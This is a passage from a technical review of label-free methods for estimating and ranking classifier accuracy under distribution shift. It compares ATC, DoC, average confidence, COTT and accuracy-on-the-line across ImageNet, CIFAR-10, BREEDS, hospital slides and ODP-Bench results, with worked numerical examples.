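COT therefore estimates the accuracy at 66%, below the classifier's maximum possible accuracy of 70%. A variant, COTT, sets a threshold on source data, as ATC does, and counts the inputs whose cost exceeds it. On Nonliving-26 with new subpopulations, COTT's average error was 10.46 points, compared with 16.56 for ATC-NE and 31.37 for AC. On the hospital slides, where half the patches contain tumour in both source and target, COTT's average error was 5.71 points, compared with 7.73 for ATC, 9.44 for AC and 5.19 for GDE, which had the lowest error of the four.

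The assumption about the class mix can also make the estimates worse. In the toxic-comments data, where the mix differs between source and target, COTT's error was 4.68 points, compared with 2.30 for ATC and 0.96 for DoC.

### DoC with a fitted line

The 2022 comparison used DoC without the regression that Guillory and colleagues had designed it for, which fits a straight line for each network relating the drop in accuracy to the drop in confidence. For example, if confidence fell by 10 points and accuracy by 15 on one corrupted test set, and by 20 and 30 on another, the line would have a slope of 1.5. If confidence then fell by 12 points on new data, the regression would subtract 18 points from the source accuracy, while plain DoC would subtract 12.

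Guillory and colleagues tested this on 12 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to large ResNets and networks trained on distorted images. They sorted the shifts into groups so that the test data never resembled the data used to fit the line. One group held corruptions such as noise, fog and pixelation, and another held mostly blur. A third held six natural shifts: three re-collected test sets, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They kept ImageNet-A separate because its makers chose its unaltered photographs to make ImageNet classifiers fail.

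The table gives the MAE in points, averaged over the networks.

| Line fitted on | Tested on | DoC with line | DoC without line | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weather and digital corruptions | Natural shifts | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Noise, weather and digital corruptions | Blur and other corruptions | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Natural shifts | Blur and other corruptions | 9.6 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Noise, weather and digital corruptions | ImageNet-A | 38.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
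| Natural shifts | ImageNet-A | 29.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 |

Assuming that accuracy stayed the same would have given an error of 23 points on the natural shifts, so even AC was a large improvement. The line cut AC's error by more than 40%, although Guillory and colleagues had fitted it only to artificial corruptions. Distances between the source and target images, which are popular in research on adapting models to new data, mostly did worse than AC on the natural shifts.

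Lines do not transfer equally well in both directions between natural and artificial shifts. Lines fitted to the natural shifts more than doubled DoC's error on the blurred images, making it worse than AC. No method gave a close estimate on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell by 87 points on average. The line also failed to help one network trained with a combination of two image-distortion methods. Such training makes a network cope better with artificial corruptions, so a line fitted to those corruptions may be a poor guide to its accuracy under other shifts.

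Garg and colleagues tested the fitted line more strictly on BREEDS. They fitted it to labelled target sets with familiar subpopulations, using a method that limits the influence of outliers, then applied it to sets with new subpopulations. ATC used no labelled target data.

| Task, novel subpopulations | ATC-MC without line | DoC with line | DoC without line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 8.01 | 8.63 | 22.18 |
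| Entity-30 | 10.21 | 12.28 | 24.71 |
| Living-17 | 10.07 | 13.65 | 24.32 |
| Nonliving-26 | 19.37 | 18.13 | 29.91 |

Fitting the line removed between 39% and 61% of DoC's error. ATC-MC still had lower error on three of the four tasks, while the fitted DoC was slightly better on Nonliving-26. ATC-MC's errors are lower here than in the main comparison, especially on Living-17. For a hospital, the main reason to prefer ATC is that fitting the line requires labelled shifted data, and a hospital that had such data could probably label some of its own images instead.

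### Do the 2022 results hold up?

ATC and early competing methods are now standard baselines. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), for example, compares against AC, DoC, IM and both versions of ATC. Two broad re-tests on images allow a check on the original figures. Lu and colleagues (2023) used ResNets and three training runs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (June 2026) also tested networks saved at different points during training. Each cell in the table gives the MAE of AC, then that of ATC-NE.

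| Target data | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 / 0.80 | 8.50 / 2.60 | 5.81 / 1.48 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 / 4.89 | 10.34 / 3.41 | 8.14 / 4.07 |
| Nonliving-26, novel subpopulations | 29.87 / 18.26 | 31.37 / 16.56 | 19.46 / 8.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 / 3.87 | 9.10 / 3.37 | 14.17 / 14.23 |
| Handwritten digits | 14.81 / 3.50 | not tested | 1.97 / 13.80 |

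On ImageNet and BREEDS, ATC remained more accurate than AC in both re-tests. In 2026, its lead disappeared on CIFAR-10 and reversed on handwritten digits, where AC was off by 2 points and ATC by 14. The digit experiments used the same three target collections in both years, but the networks were fully connected in 2022 and convolutional in 2026. On CIFAR-10, the networks saved early in training may partly explain the change. The choice of network can determine which estimator is more accurate on a given dataset.

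The results also differed on text. For toxic comments, Garg and colleagues had found errors of 7.14 for ATC and 10.99 for DoC, whereas Lu and colleagues found 2.30 and 0.96. The target sets may explain some of the difference, since Garg and colleagues had sorted the comments by the demographic group they mention. On microscope images of cells, AC did slightly better than both versions of ATC in 2023. Lu and colleagues' table probably contains a copying error, because its rows for Living-17 and Entity-13 with new subpopulations are identical for seven of the eight methods.

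The average errors across all 18 groups of target data in the 2026 study were 12.30 points for AC, 12.70 for DoC, 8.45 for ATC-MC, 8.48 for ATC-NE and 6.72 for COTT. DoC no longer had its small advantage over AC. The study's own method, which checks the classifier's predictions against those of CLIP, a model trained on a large and varied collection of images with captions, had the lowest average error, 6.53. It reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 to 3.24 points, but its error on handwritten digits was 12.42, and it had the lowest error in only 6 of the 18 groups.

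### How closely the estimates track accuracy

Deng and colleagues' October 2025 comparison of twelve measures used R² instead of average error. For each of the sixteen pairings of a network with a collection of test sets, they transformed each measure and the true accuracy onto a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line between the two. The average R² was 0.891 for ATC, 0.865 for DoC and 0.863 for AC. A selection of the pairings shows how R² varied between them.

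| Test sets | Network | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | VGG-11 | .932 | .940 | .939 |
| Bird species, corrupted | ResNet-50 | .861 | .804 | .851 |
| Bird species, corrupted | ResNet-101 | .533 | .543 | .461 |
| Bird species, corrupted | PMG | .923 | .889 | .970 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT | .970 | .970 | .977 |
| ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt | .543 | .543 | .409 |
| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ConvNeXt | .964 | .964 | .976 |
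| ImageNet-3D | ConvNeXt | .969 | .969 | .982 |

ATC's R² was above 0.93 in twelve of the sixteen pairings. Two poor results, 0.409 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C and 0.461 for ResNet-101 on the bird images, lowered the average, but the average alone would not warn someone choosing an estimator about either one. Neither failure can be attributed to the network design or the dataset alone. ATC did very well with ConvNeXt on ImageNet-3D, and it did well on ImageNet-C with a CLIP model that has the same kind of image network. It also tracked accuracy on the bird images far better for ResNet-50, which differs from ResNet-101 mainly in having fewer layers.

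The nuclear norm, which also reflects how widely a network's predictions spread across the classes, was the most reliable measure. It averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.964.

### Why a high R² can hide a biased estimate

The hypothetical Estimator A was always 10 points too high and had an R² of 1. R² can also be 1 when the bias grows as accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier's true accuracies on four datasets are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the estimates are 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, but every estimate is too high, by 20 points on average and by 35 points on the dataset where the classifier is least accurate.

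AC and DoC also show that R² does not measure how accurate the estimates are. For one network and a fixed set of classes, they differ by a constant, and adding a constant does not change how well a line fits. On an ordinary scale their R² would be identical, even if one estimated accuracy far better than the other. The small differences in the table presumably come from the transformed scale that Deng and colleagues used. Guillory and colleagues ran into this problem with a family of scores that measures how easily a simple model can tell source images from target images. These scores correlated with the fall in accuracy better than anything except the confidence-based scores. But when they used lines fitted on corruptions to turn the scores into predictions, the errors on natural shifts were the largest of all the methods they tried.

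R² also depends on how much the true accuracy varies across datasets. For an unbiased estimator whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, R² is about 0.93 if the true accuracies are spread evenly from 10% to 75%, as they might be for a collection that runs from mild to severe corruption. It is about 0.25 if they are spread evenly from 65% to 75%. A high R² on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't mean that a hospital could use ATC to detect a drop in accuracy from 74% to 70%.

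Most of these experiments also hold class balance fixed. Deng and colleagues made unbalanced versions of ImageNet-C, in which the rarest class had between 10% and 80% as many images as the most common. They fitted the lines on balanced data and tested eight measures, not including ATC, with a vision transformer. AC and DoC stayed close to their lines at every level of imbalance, but the nuclear norm and COT drifted when the ratio fell below 40%. However, Li and colleagues argue that when the training data are unbalanced, using a single correction for all classes, as DoC and ATC do, can increase the errors for individual classes.

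Lines fitted to corruptions may not suit natural data either. For DenseNet, Deng and colleagues plotted the natural test sets alongside lines fitted to ImageNet-C. With the nuclear norm, the natural sets fell near the line. With ATC and DoC, two of them lay far from it, the sketches and ObjectNet (photographs taken to avoid the usual backgrounds and viewpoints). Across their experiments, the measures other than the nuclear norm tended to underestimate accuracy on the harder sets when used with a fitted line. Without a line, AC and ATC usually overestimate accuracy.

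## Experiments that rank many models on one dataset

A hospital might need to choose which of ten classifiers will be most accurate on its unlabelled images. To test methods for making this choice, researchers run dozens or hundreds of models on the same target dataset and score each one without using the labels. They then use the labels to check whether the models with higher scores were more accurate.

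AC and DoC track changes in a single network's accuracy equally well, because their estimates differ only by the network's overconfidence on source data, which is fixed. That overconfidence varies between networks, so it can distort a ranking. AC may rank the most overconfident of ten networks first when DoC would not.

### Comparing two orderings

For n models, with dᵢ the difference between model i's place when ordered by score and its place when ordered by true accuracy, Spearman's ρ is

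ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a score ranks four models correctly except that it swaps the best two. Two models' ranks are then off by 1 and the other two are correct, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the worst two also gives 0.8, although that mistake wouldn't matter to someone who wants only the best model. Weighted Kendall's τ penalises the swap at the top more.

ρ is noisy when few models are ranked. If a score were unrelated to accuracy, chance would typically move ρ about 0.15 from zero with 45 models and about 0.06 with 262.

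*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten methods, shows with examples that R² is a poor substitute for ρ here. On the paintings in PACS, the energy-based score MDE had an R² of 0.881 but a ρ of −0.911, because the points lay close to a line that sloped the wrong way. On the photographs in Office-Home, MaNo had an R² of 0.912 but a ρ of only 0.475, because a few very inaccurate models largely determined the fit.

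### The pools of models

The 2024 study by Tu and colleagues used 173 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with many architectures and training recipes, plus 89 vision-language models. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with captions and need no training on ImageNet's labels. Given a short description of each class, such as "A picture of" followed by the class name, they choose the description that best fits the image.

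The study used 65 networks for CIFAR-10. For the hospital slides, it used 45 networks that differed in architecture and random seed. The DomainNet models were trained with nine domain-adaptation algorithms, which use unlabelled target images during training. The whole collection had 573 models.

Deng and colleagues extended this work in October 2025. They compared twelve measures, including DoC, instead of five, and added the camera-trap photographs from iWildCam. The two studies share several authors and much of their design, so the later results are not an independent check.

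| Source data | Models, 2024 | Models, 2025 | Target datasets, 2024 | Target datasets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 173 + 89 vision-language | 180 + 90 vision-language | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65 | 65 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital slides | 45 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| DomainNet | not stated | not stated | 1 | 1 |
| iWildCam | none | 66 | 0 | 1 |

The results do not seem to depend much on how many models are ranked. Tu and colleagues repeated the ranking by average confidence with a random fifth of the models. On ImageNet-R, weighted Kendall's τ was 0.841, compared with 0.884 for all the models, and on ImageNet-V2 it was 0.540, compared with 0.597.

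### Average results

On the six shifted versions of ImageNet, ATC-MC had the highest average ρ of the four measures below. The last column combines the hospital slides with DomainNet.

| Measure (2024) | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Slides and DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC-MC | .942 | .721 | .201 |
| Softmax gap | .857 | .561 | .300 |
| Average confidence | .810 | .518 | .298 |
| Accuracy-on-the-line | .627 | .830 | .165 |

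On ImageNet, the four measures came in the same order by weighted Kendall's τ, with ATC at 0.916 and accuracy-on-the-line (AoL) at 0.594. On CIFAR-10, AoL had the highest average only because ATC failed on one of the three datasets, which consisted of heavily noisy images. ATC was ahead on the other two. No measure in the table ranked the models well on the slides and DomainNet.

Tu and colleagues also report averages of 0.747 for ATC, 0.675 for the softmax gap, 0.637 for average confidence and 0.598 for AoL across all eleven datasets. Six of the eleven are ImageNet datasets, so they make up more than half of each average. Weighting the three groups of datasets equally lowers ATC to 0.621 and puts both average confidence and AoL at 0.54.

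Deng and colleagues did give the three groups equal weight.

| Measure (2025) | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Slides, DomainNet and iWildCam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | .942 | .788 | .551 | .760 |
| DoC | .935 | .753 | .547 | .746 |
| Average confidence | .809 | .592 | .567 | .656 |

ATC's figure rose from 0.621 to 0.760 in a like-for-like comparison, though its two overall figures, 0.747 and 0.760, are close. Most of this increase comes from the last group, where the correlation on DomainNet was higher than before and iWildCam was a new and easier test. Average confidence, which uses no source data, still did slightly better than ATC in that group.

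The CIFAR-10 averages for 2025 may count one result twice. Four of the measures, including ATC and average confidence, have the same correlation to three decimal places on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which is unlikely for two different test sets. Leaving out one of the two test sets lowers the CIFAR-10 average to 0.720 for ATC and 0.511 for average confidence, but the order of the three measures stays the same. In both studies, a measure that combined confidence with dispersity (how widely a model's predictions spread over the classes) had the highest overall average, ahead of ATC.

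### Ranking by source accuracy

AoL ranks models by source accuracy alone. *Accuracy on the Line* found the pattern it relies on, which is that when models' target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line. The paper documented this across architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and training times.

The line is straighter after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the transformation, the pattern is

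Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues estimated a = 0.946 and b = −0.309 for ImageNet-V2. A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore get about 64% of ImageNet-V2 right, and a model with 80% should get about 69%. Ranking the models doesn't require the values of a and b, because as long as a is positive, the model with the higher source accuracy also has the higher target accuracy.

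How closely models follow the line depends on the dataset. Baek and colleagues found an R² of 0.997 on ImageNet-V2, 0.998 on satellite photographs and 0.995 on foggy CIFAR-10 images. On iWildCam it was 0.738, although *Accuracy on the Line* lists that dataset among those with strong correlations. On the hospital slides it was 0.263.

Estimating a and b directly requires labelled target data. Baek and colleagues avoided this by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks make the same prediction, which can be computed without labels. They measured agreement for many pairs of networks on both source and target data, and it usually followed a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. One can therefore fit a line to the agreements and use it to convert each model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. Where the pattern held, the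 average error was at most 2 percentage points.

Agreement can also show when source accuracy is a poor guide, which source accuracy alone can't. On the hospital slides and iWildCam, the agreements were scattered too, with R² values of 0.226 and 0.424 respectively, so someone with a pool of networks and unlabelled images could have noticed the problem. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests.

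The accuracy line can fail in several ways. Tu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same source accuracy have very different target accuracies on the hospital slides, and models do badly on the DomainNet target whatever their source accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative, so that the models with the best source accuracy do worst on the target.

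### What happens when supervised and vision-language models are mixed

In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, AoL had a ρ of 0.954 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.505 on sketches and 0.452 on artistic renditions. The correlation probably fell because the pool mixes vision-language models with ordinary supervised models. The two kinds follow different lines, and the vision-language models don't all follow the same one. An invented pool of six models illustrates the effect.

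| Model | Source accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised 1 | 84% | 55% |
| Supervised 2 | 80% | 50% |
| Supervised 3 | 76% | 45% |
| Vision-language 1 | 74% | 70% |
| Vision-language 2 | 70% | 66% |
| Vision-language 3 | 66% | 62% |

Within each family, source accuracy ranks the models in the same order as accuracy on the sketches, so ρ is 1. Over all six models, the two rankings place every model three positions apart, and ρ is 1 − 324/210 = −0.54. Choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would give one that gets 55% of the sketches right when another gets 70%.

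Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, describe the same problem in real models. Vision-language models often do better on shifted data than supervised models with similar source accuracy. They also learned from a far larger and more varied collection than ImageNet, so their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images is only a stand-in for source accuracy. The average of 0.627 for AoL therefore applies to a mix of supervised and vision-language models. Tu and colleagues do not report a separate figure for the supervised models, for which AoL would probably do better.

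### Why ATC ranks well on mild shifts

ATC starts from each model's measured source accuracy and corrects it by the share of predictions that a shift moves across the threshold. When the shift is mild, this correction is small, so the estimate depends mostly on accuracy measured with labels. This probably explains ATC's strong results on re-collected test sets, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

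DoC has the same structure and makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose model X is overconfident and model Y is underconfident.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Average confidence, source | 90% | 78% |
| Average confidence, target | 86% | 74% |
| DoC | 76% | 78% |
| True target accuracy | 75% | 77% |

AC puts X 12 points ahead of Y because the two models differ far more in confidence than in accuracy. DoC subtracts only the 4-point fall in confidence from each model's source accuracy and puts Y first.

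The results on ImageNet fit this explanation. ATC's ρ was higher than average confidence's by 0.28 on the re-collected ImageNet-V2 and by 0.07 to 0.12 on the other five sets. Part of the gap between ImageNet-V2 and the other sets may arise because harder datasets probably spread accuracies further apart, so that differences in overconfidence change the models' ranking less.

How a method adjusts its estimates for the new dataset matters, as well as the source data it starts from. On sketches, ATC had a ρ of 0.981 and AoL 0.505, although both use the same labelled source data. Presumably the supervised models lost much more confidence on sketches than the vision-language models did, and ATC lowered their estimates accordingly.

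As the shift grows, the correction makes up more of the estimate. If two models each lose 40 points of accuracy, but confidence falls by 15 points for the first and 30 for the second, the correction is wrong by 25 points for the first and 10 for the second, which is easily enough to put them in the wrong order. Deng and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker results of ATC and DoC on the slides, DomainNet and iWildCam to thresholds that no longer fit the new data.

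### The price of labelled source data

ATC and DoC need labelled source data for every model in the pool, whereas average confidence and the softmax gap need only the target images. This can be an obstacle for a hospital comparing ten commercial classifiers, because the suppliers may not release their validation images or the calibration figures derived from them. Tu and colleagues add that a good source test set is hard to design, and that images set aside for it can't be used for training.

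Where average confidence falls short of ATC, the softmax gap makes up part of the difference with no extra work, except on two-class tasks such as the hospital slides. On the ImageNet sets it made up about a third, scoring 0.857 against 0.810 for average confidence and 0.942 for ATC.

In these experiments, the models for one task also share a single source validation set, but suppliers usually test on their own data. If one supplier reported 95% accuracy on easy images and another reported 90% on hard ones, AoL would rank the first model higher just because its images were easier. ATC and DoC are partly protected because they also use the model's confidence on those images, but these experiments don't test how well they rank models validated on different data.

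### ODP-Bench: 29 datasets and 1,444 models

The 2025 benchmark by Yu and colleagues covers far more kinds of shift. It has 29 target datasets, all images except for two collections of text:

- six variants of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of them corrupted by software;
- eight variants of ImageNet, also with two corrupted sets;
- six datasets from *WILDS*, including the hospital slides, satellite photographs and camera traps;
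- six collections, such as PACS, that cover several styles, backgrounds or locations, where models train on some and face the rest;
- three datasets on which a model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as telling water birds from land birds by the background, with a target made up only of cases where the shortcut fails.

The 1,444 models include 109 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, 57 networks for CIFAR-10 and 108 for CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues trained the remaining 1,170 for the other datasets. On PACS, for example, each ranking covers 30 models, one for each combination of two architectures, three sets of starting weights and five random seeds.

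Six of the ten methods are ATC, DoC, MaNo, MDE, COT and COTT. The other four are agreement, neighbourhood invariance, the nuclear norm and the dispersion score. Agreement uses the method of Baek and colleagues. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered. The nuclear norm reflects both confidence and dispersity, and the dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features. Yu and colleagues report ρ for each method on each dataset but don't average it by method, so the averages below are calculated from their results. They consider a method effective if its ρ is above 0.7.

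| Method | 4 corrupted sets | 25 other sets | All 29 sets | Sets with ρ above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | .86 | .65 | .68 | 19 |
| Agreement | .91 | .63 | .67 | 20 |
| COTT | .91 | .54 | .59 | 18 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | .75 | .47 | .51 | 15 of 27 |
| Dispersion score | .62 | .45 | .47 | 7 |
| Nuclear norm | .73 | .42 | .46 | 7 |
| COT | .76 | .29 | .36 | 7 |
| MaNo | .63 | .30 | .34 | 4 |
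| DoC | .69 | .19 | .26 | 5 |
| MDE | −.60 | −.30 | −.34 | 0 |

ATC has the highest average, but its lead over Agreement is too small to be meaningful. Its ρ was negative on only one dataset, at −0.095, whereas its closest competitors, Agreement and COTT, sometimes ranked the models in nearly the reverse of their true order. MDE's figures are negative mostly because its score tends to fall as accuracy rises, and reversing the score would still give an average of only 0.34.

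Every method did better on the corrupted sets, which earlier studies used most. On those four sets alone, ATC would have come third. Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This is too harsh for ATC, whose ρ was above 0.7 on 16 of the 25 other sets and above 0.95 on five of them: ImageNet-V2, sketches, satellite photographs, cell images and NICO++, where the backgrounds of the photographs change. Knowing that a shift is natural is therefore little help in predicting whether ATC will rank models well.

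On NICO++, nearly every method worked. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a new background changes the inputs but hardly affects how labels depend on them. Most methods did badly on the three shortcut datasets, probably because the models are confidently wrong there. The dispersion score was the exception, with an average ρ of 0.62 across those three.

DoC's low average may be partly due to its definition, which Yu and colleagues describe as only the change in average confidence, without the source accuracy. Its ρ was 0.338 on artistic renditions and 0.480 on sketches, compared with 0.953 and 0.955 for the full version that Deng and colleagues tested. The two studies also used different pools of models, which may explain some of the gap.

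The results on ImageNet-V2 support the explanation for ATC's success on mild shifts. The source-data threshold that COTT adds to COT raised ρ from 0.357 to 0.986. ATC reached 0.993, almost the same as in the two other studies. The nuclear norm, which uses no source data, had a ρ of 0.260 on these 109 models but 0.939 on the mixed pool of Deng and colleagues. On this dataset, ATC, which adjusts to each model, gave stable results across pools, while the nuclear norm's results depended heavily on the choice of models.

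How the models were trained also made some difference to ATC's ranking. Yu and colleagues trained more models on PACS with four methods meant to improve performance on shifted data. ATC's ρ ranged from 0.698 to 0.784 across these methods, compared with 0.708 for standard training. ATC ranked models better when they started from CLIP's weights than when they started from weights trained on ImageNet labels. Most estimation methods ranked vision transformers less well than ResNets, but ATC did not.

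A high ρ doesn't guarantee that the top models are in the right order. In one NICO++ experiment, ATC had a ρ of 0.952 over all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. Eight of those ten were still among the true top ten, so a user who picked any of ATC's ten would probably have got a good model.

The ten methods include neither average confidence nor AoL, so the benchmark does not show how much ATC improves on choosing the model with the best source accuracy. This comparison matters most for pools of similar supervised models, where source accuracy is often a good guide.

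## Where the rankings of models break down

ATC and average confidence ranked models poorly on three datasets, and less well than usual on a fourth, in experiments by Tu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each method's scores and the models' true performance. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the 2024 paper and the second from the 2025 one.

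| Target data | Source accuracy (AoL) | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | .641 | .051 / .049 | .219 / .220 |
| Hospital slides | −.021 | .192 / .192 | −.111 / .111 |
| DomainNet | .350 | .403 / .598 | .513 / .706 |
| ImageNet-A | .593 | .756 / .754 | .830 / .828 |

### Heavy noise on CIFAR-10

With 65 networks, chance alone typically moves ρ about 0.13 from zero. On the noisy images, average confidence therefore ranked the networks no better than a random order would, and ATC did only slightly better. Source accuracy was a better guide, but still a weak one. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) report that under shifts like this one, networks with 92 to 95% source accuracy can have anywhere from 10 to 50% target accuracy.

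Their explanation starts from a theorem in *Accuracy on the Line* about two classes whose features follow bell curves, and linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the features. Such a classifier's accuracy is Φ(mean/spread), where the mean and spread are those of the weighted sum for one class, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. If a shift multiplies all the means by α and all the spreads by γ, every classifier's probit accuracy, which is mean/spread, changes by the same factor, α/γ, so the models keep their order. Noise breaks this condition because it adds the same spread to every feature, which does the most harm to features with small values.

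Suppose network A relies on a feature that averages 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with a spread of 0.1. Network B relies on a feature that averages 2 for the first class and −2 for the second, with a spread of 1. Both networks are perfectly calibrated on the source data. Now suppose noise with a spread of 1 is added to both features.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy and average confidence | 97.7% | 97.7% |
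| Accuracy with noise | 57.9% | 92.1% |
| Average confidence with noise | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| ATC estimate with noise | 98.4% | 95.7% |

Source accuracy doesn't distinguish the two networks, and both confidence-based estimators rank the wrong one higher. Network A learned to treat a value of 0.2 as strong evidence, so random values around 1 make it extremely confident.

Kim and colleagues tested the explanation on real networks by changing how the networks process the noisy images. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and spreads stored during training. BN_Adapt replaces these with values computed from the target images, without labels. In the features just before the final layer, this raised the similarity between source and target class means from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity between the shapes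 of the spreads rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The R² between source and target accuracy rose from at most 0.39 to 0.99, and the slope of the line was 0.758, close to the theorem's prediction of 0.751.

Two further results support the explanation. Networks with a different kind of normalisation, whose features were better aligned to begin with (0.94 and 0.85), had an R² of 0.56 without adaptation. Adapting only the final layer, which leaves the features misaligned, gave an R² of 0.80. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why adaptation aligns the features, but they did intervene on the networks to test the link between misaligned features and poor rankings by source accuracy.

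The effect of adaptation on confidence-based estimators was measured as average error, not as rankings of models. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, adapting with TENT, which adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more certain, cut ATC's error from 8.31 to 4.25 points and average confidence's from 17.42 to 7.66. On ImageNet-C, however, it raised ATC's error from 3.95 to 5.98. Adaptation also changes the classifier, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to evaluate a model as it stands.

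### The hospital slides

The two papers give ATC's correlation on the slides as −0.111 and 0.111. Each figure is consistent with the group average in its own paper, so the averages don't show which is right. Counting the share below the threshold instead of above it would have reversed ATC's sign on every dataset, but the other signs match, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because with 45 models a ρ of 0.11 in either direction would be expected from chance alone.

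Tu and colleagues suggest underspecification as the cause, an idea they take from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. A task is underspecified if the training data allow many solutions that do equally well on source data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, one network might recognise tumours by the arrangement of cells and another partly by the colour of a hospital's stain, and we could not tell them apart from the source data alone.

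Experiments support the first half of this explanation. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained a range of models on the slides and compared their accuracy at two hospitals absent from the training data. Source accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at either hospital. Tu and colleagues did not test the second half, the speculation that reliance on spurious features produces the differences.

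On the slides, TENT raised the R² between source and target accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97, cut the networks' average error rate from 34% to 14%, and cut ATC's estimation error from 14.91 to 3.00 points. Since recalculating a few averages and spreads on the new hospital's images helped this much, the trouble probably lies in how the networks represent those images, as it would if the stain had changed. This evidence is indirect because Kim and colleagues measured the alignment of features only on noisy CIFAR-10, not on the slides.

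### DomainNet and ImageNet-A

The domain-adaptation algorithms used to train the DomainNet models can raise target accuracy without raising source accuracy. For example, a conventionally trained model might score 62% on source data and 25% on target data, while an adapted one might score 60% and 35%. Tu and colleagues suggest this is probably why source accuracy and ATC did poorly, but they did not compare pools with and without adapted models.

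A second possible cause is that models do badly on DomainNet's new styles regardless of their source accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found that DenseNet169 got 39% of images wrong in the styles it was trained on and 79% wrong in the others. If all the models in a pool do badly, small differences determine their ranking. Nobody has tested which cause matters more.

On DomainNet, ATC's ρ rose from 0.513 in the 2024 paper to 0.706 in the 2025 paper, and the ρ of average confidence rose by a similar amount. Neither paper explains the change or states how many models it ranked, so they may have ranked different sets of models.

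ImageNet-A is a milder case. ATC's ρ of about 0.83 is low only compared with the 0.94 to 0.99 it reached on the other ImageNet sets, and its weighted Kendall's τ of 0.895 indicates that it ordered the best models fairly well. ImageNet classifiers tend to get these images wrong, so confident mistakes are a plausible cause, but neither study examined why ATC did worse there.

### When predictions collapse onto a few classes

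Average confidence and ATC ignore how a network's predictions are spread across classes, which accounts for much of their failure on noisy CIFAR-10 and probably part of it on the slides and DomainNet. When the data shift, a network often assigns most inputs to a few classes. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) measured how evenly four ImageNet networks spread their predictions over the 1,000 classes on each of the 95 corrupted test sets. For every network, evenness correlated with accuracy across the test sets, with ρ above 0.95.

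Collapse of this kind need not lower confidence. Take three inputs, one from each of three classes, and two models.

| True class | Spread model's probabilities | Collapsed model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8, .1, .1 | .8, .1, .1 |
| 2 | .1, .8, .1 | .8, .1, .1 |
| 3 | .1, .1, .8 | .8, .1, .1 |

The spread model gets all three inputs right, and the collapsed model gets one. Average confidence is 0.8 for both, and with a threshold of 0.65, ATC estimates 100% accuracy for both. Entropy and the softmax gap are also the same for both models. All these scores are computed one row at a time, and the two models' rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so the scores miss the collapse, which is visible only in the columns.

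Lu and colleagues proved a related result about average confidence. Its estimate of the error rate is the distance between the model's probabilities and the labels the model predicted, and no other labels would give a smaller distance. Average confidence is therefore the most optimistic estimate of this type. In the example, it estimates the collapsed model's error rate at 20%, but the true rate is 67%.

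Lu and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images to test whether this optimism grows with collapse. The error of average confidence was larger when the mix of predicted classes was further from the true mix, as was the error of the method that uses disagreement between two networks. They describe the link as empirical, since it has not been proved that collapse must make a network overconfident.

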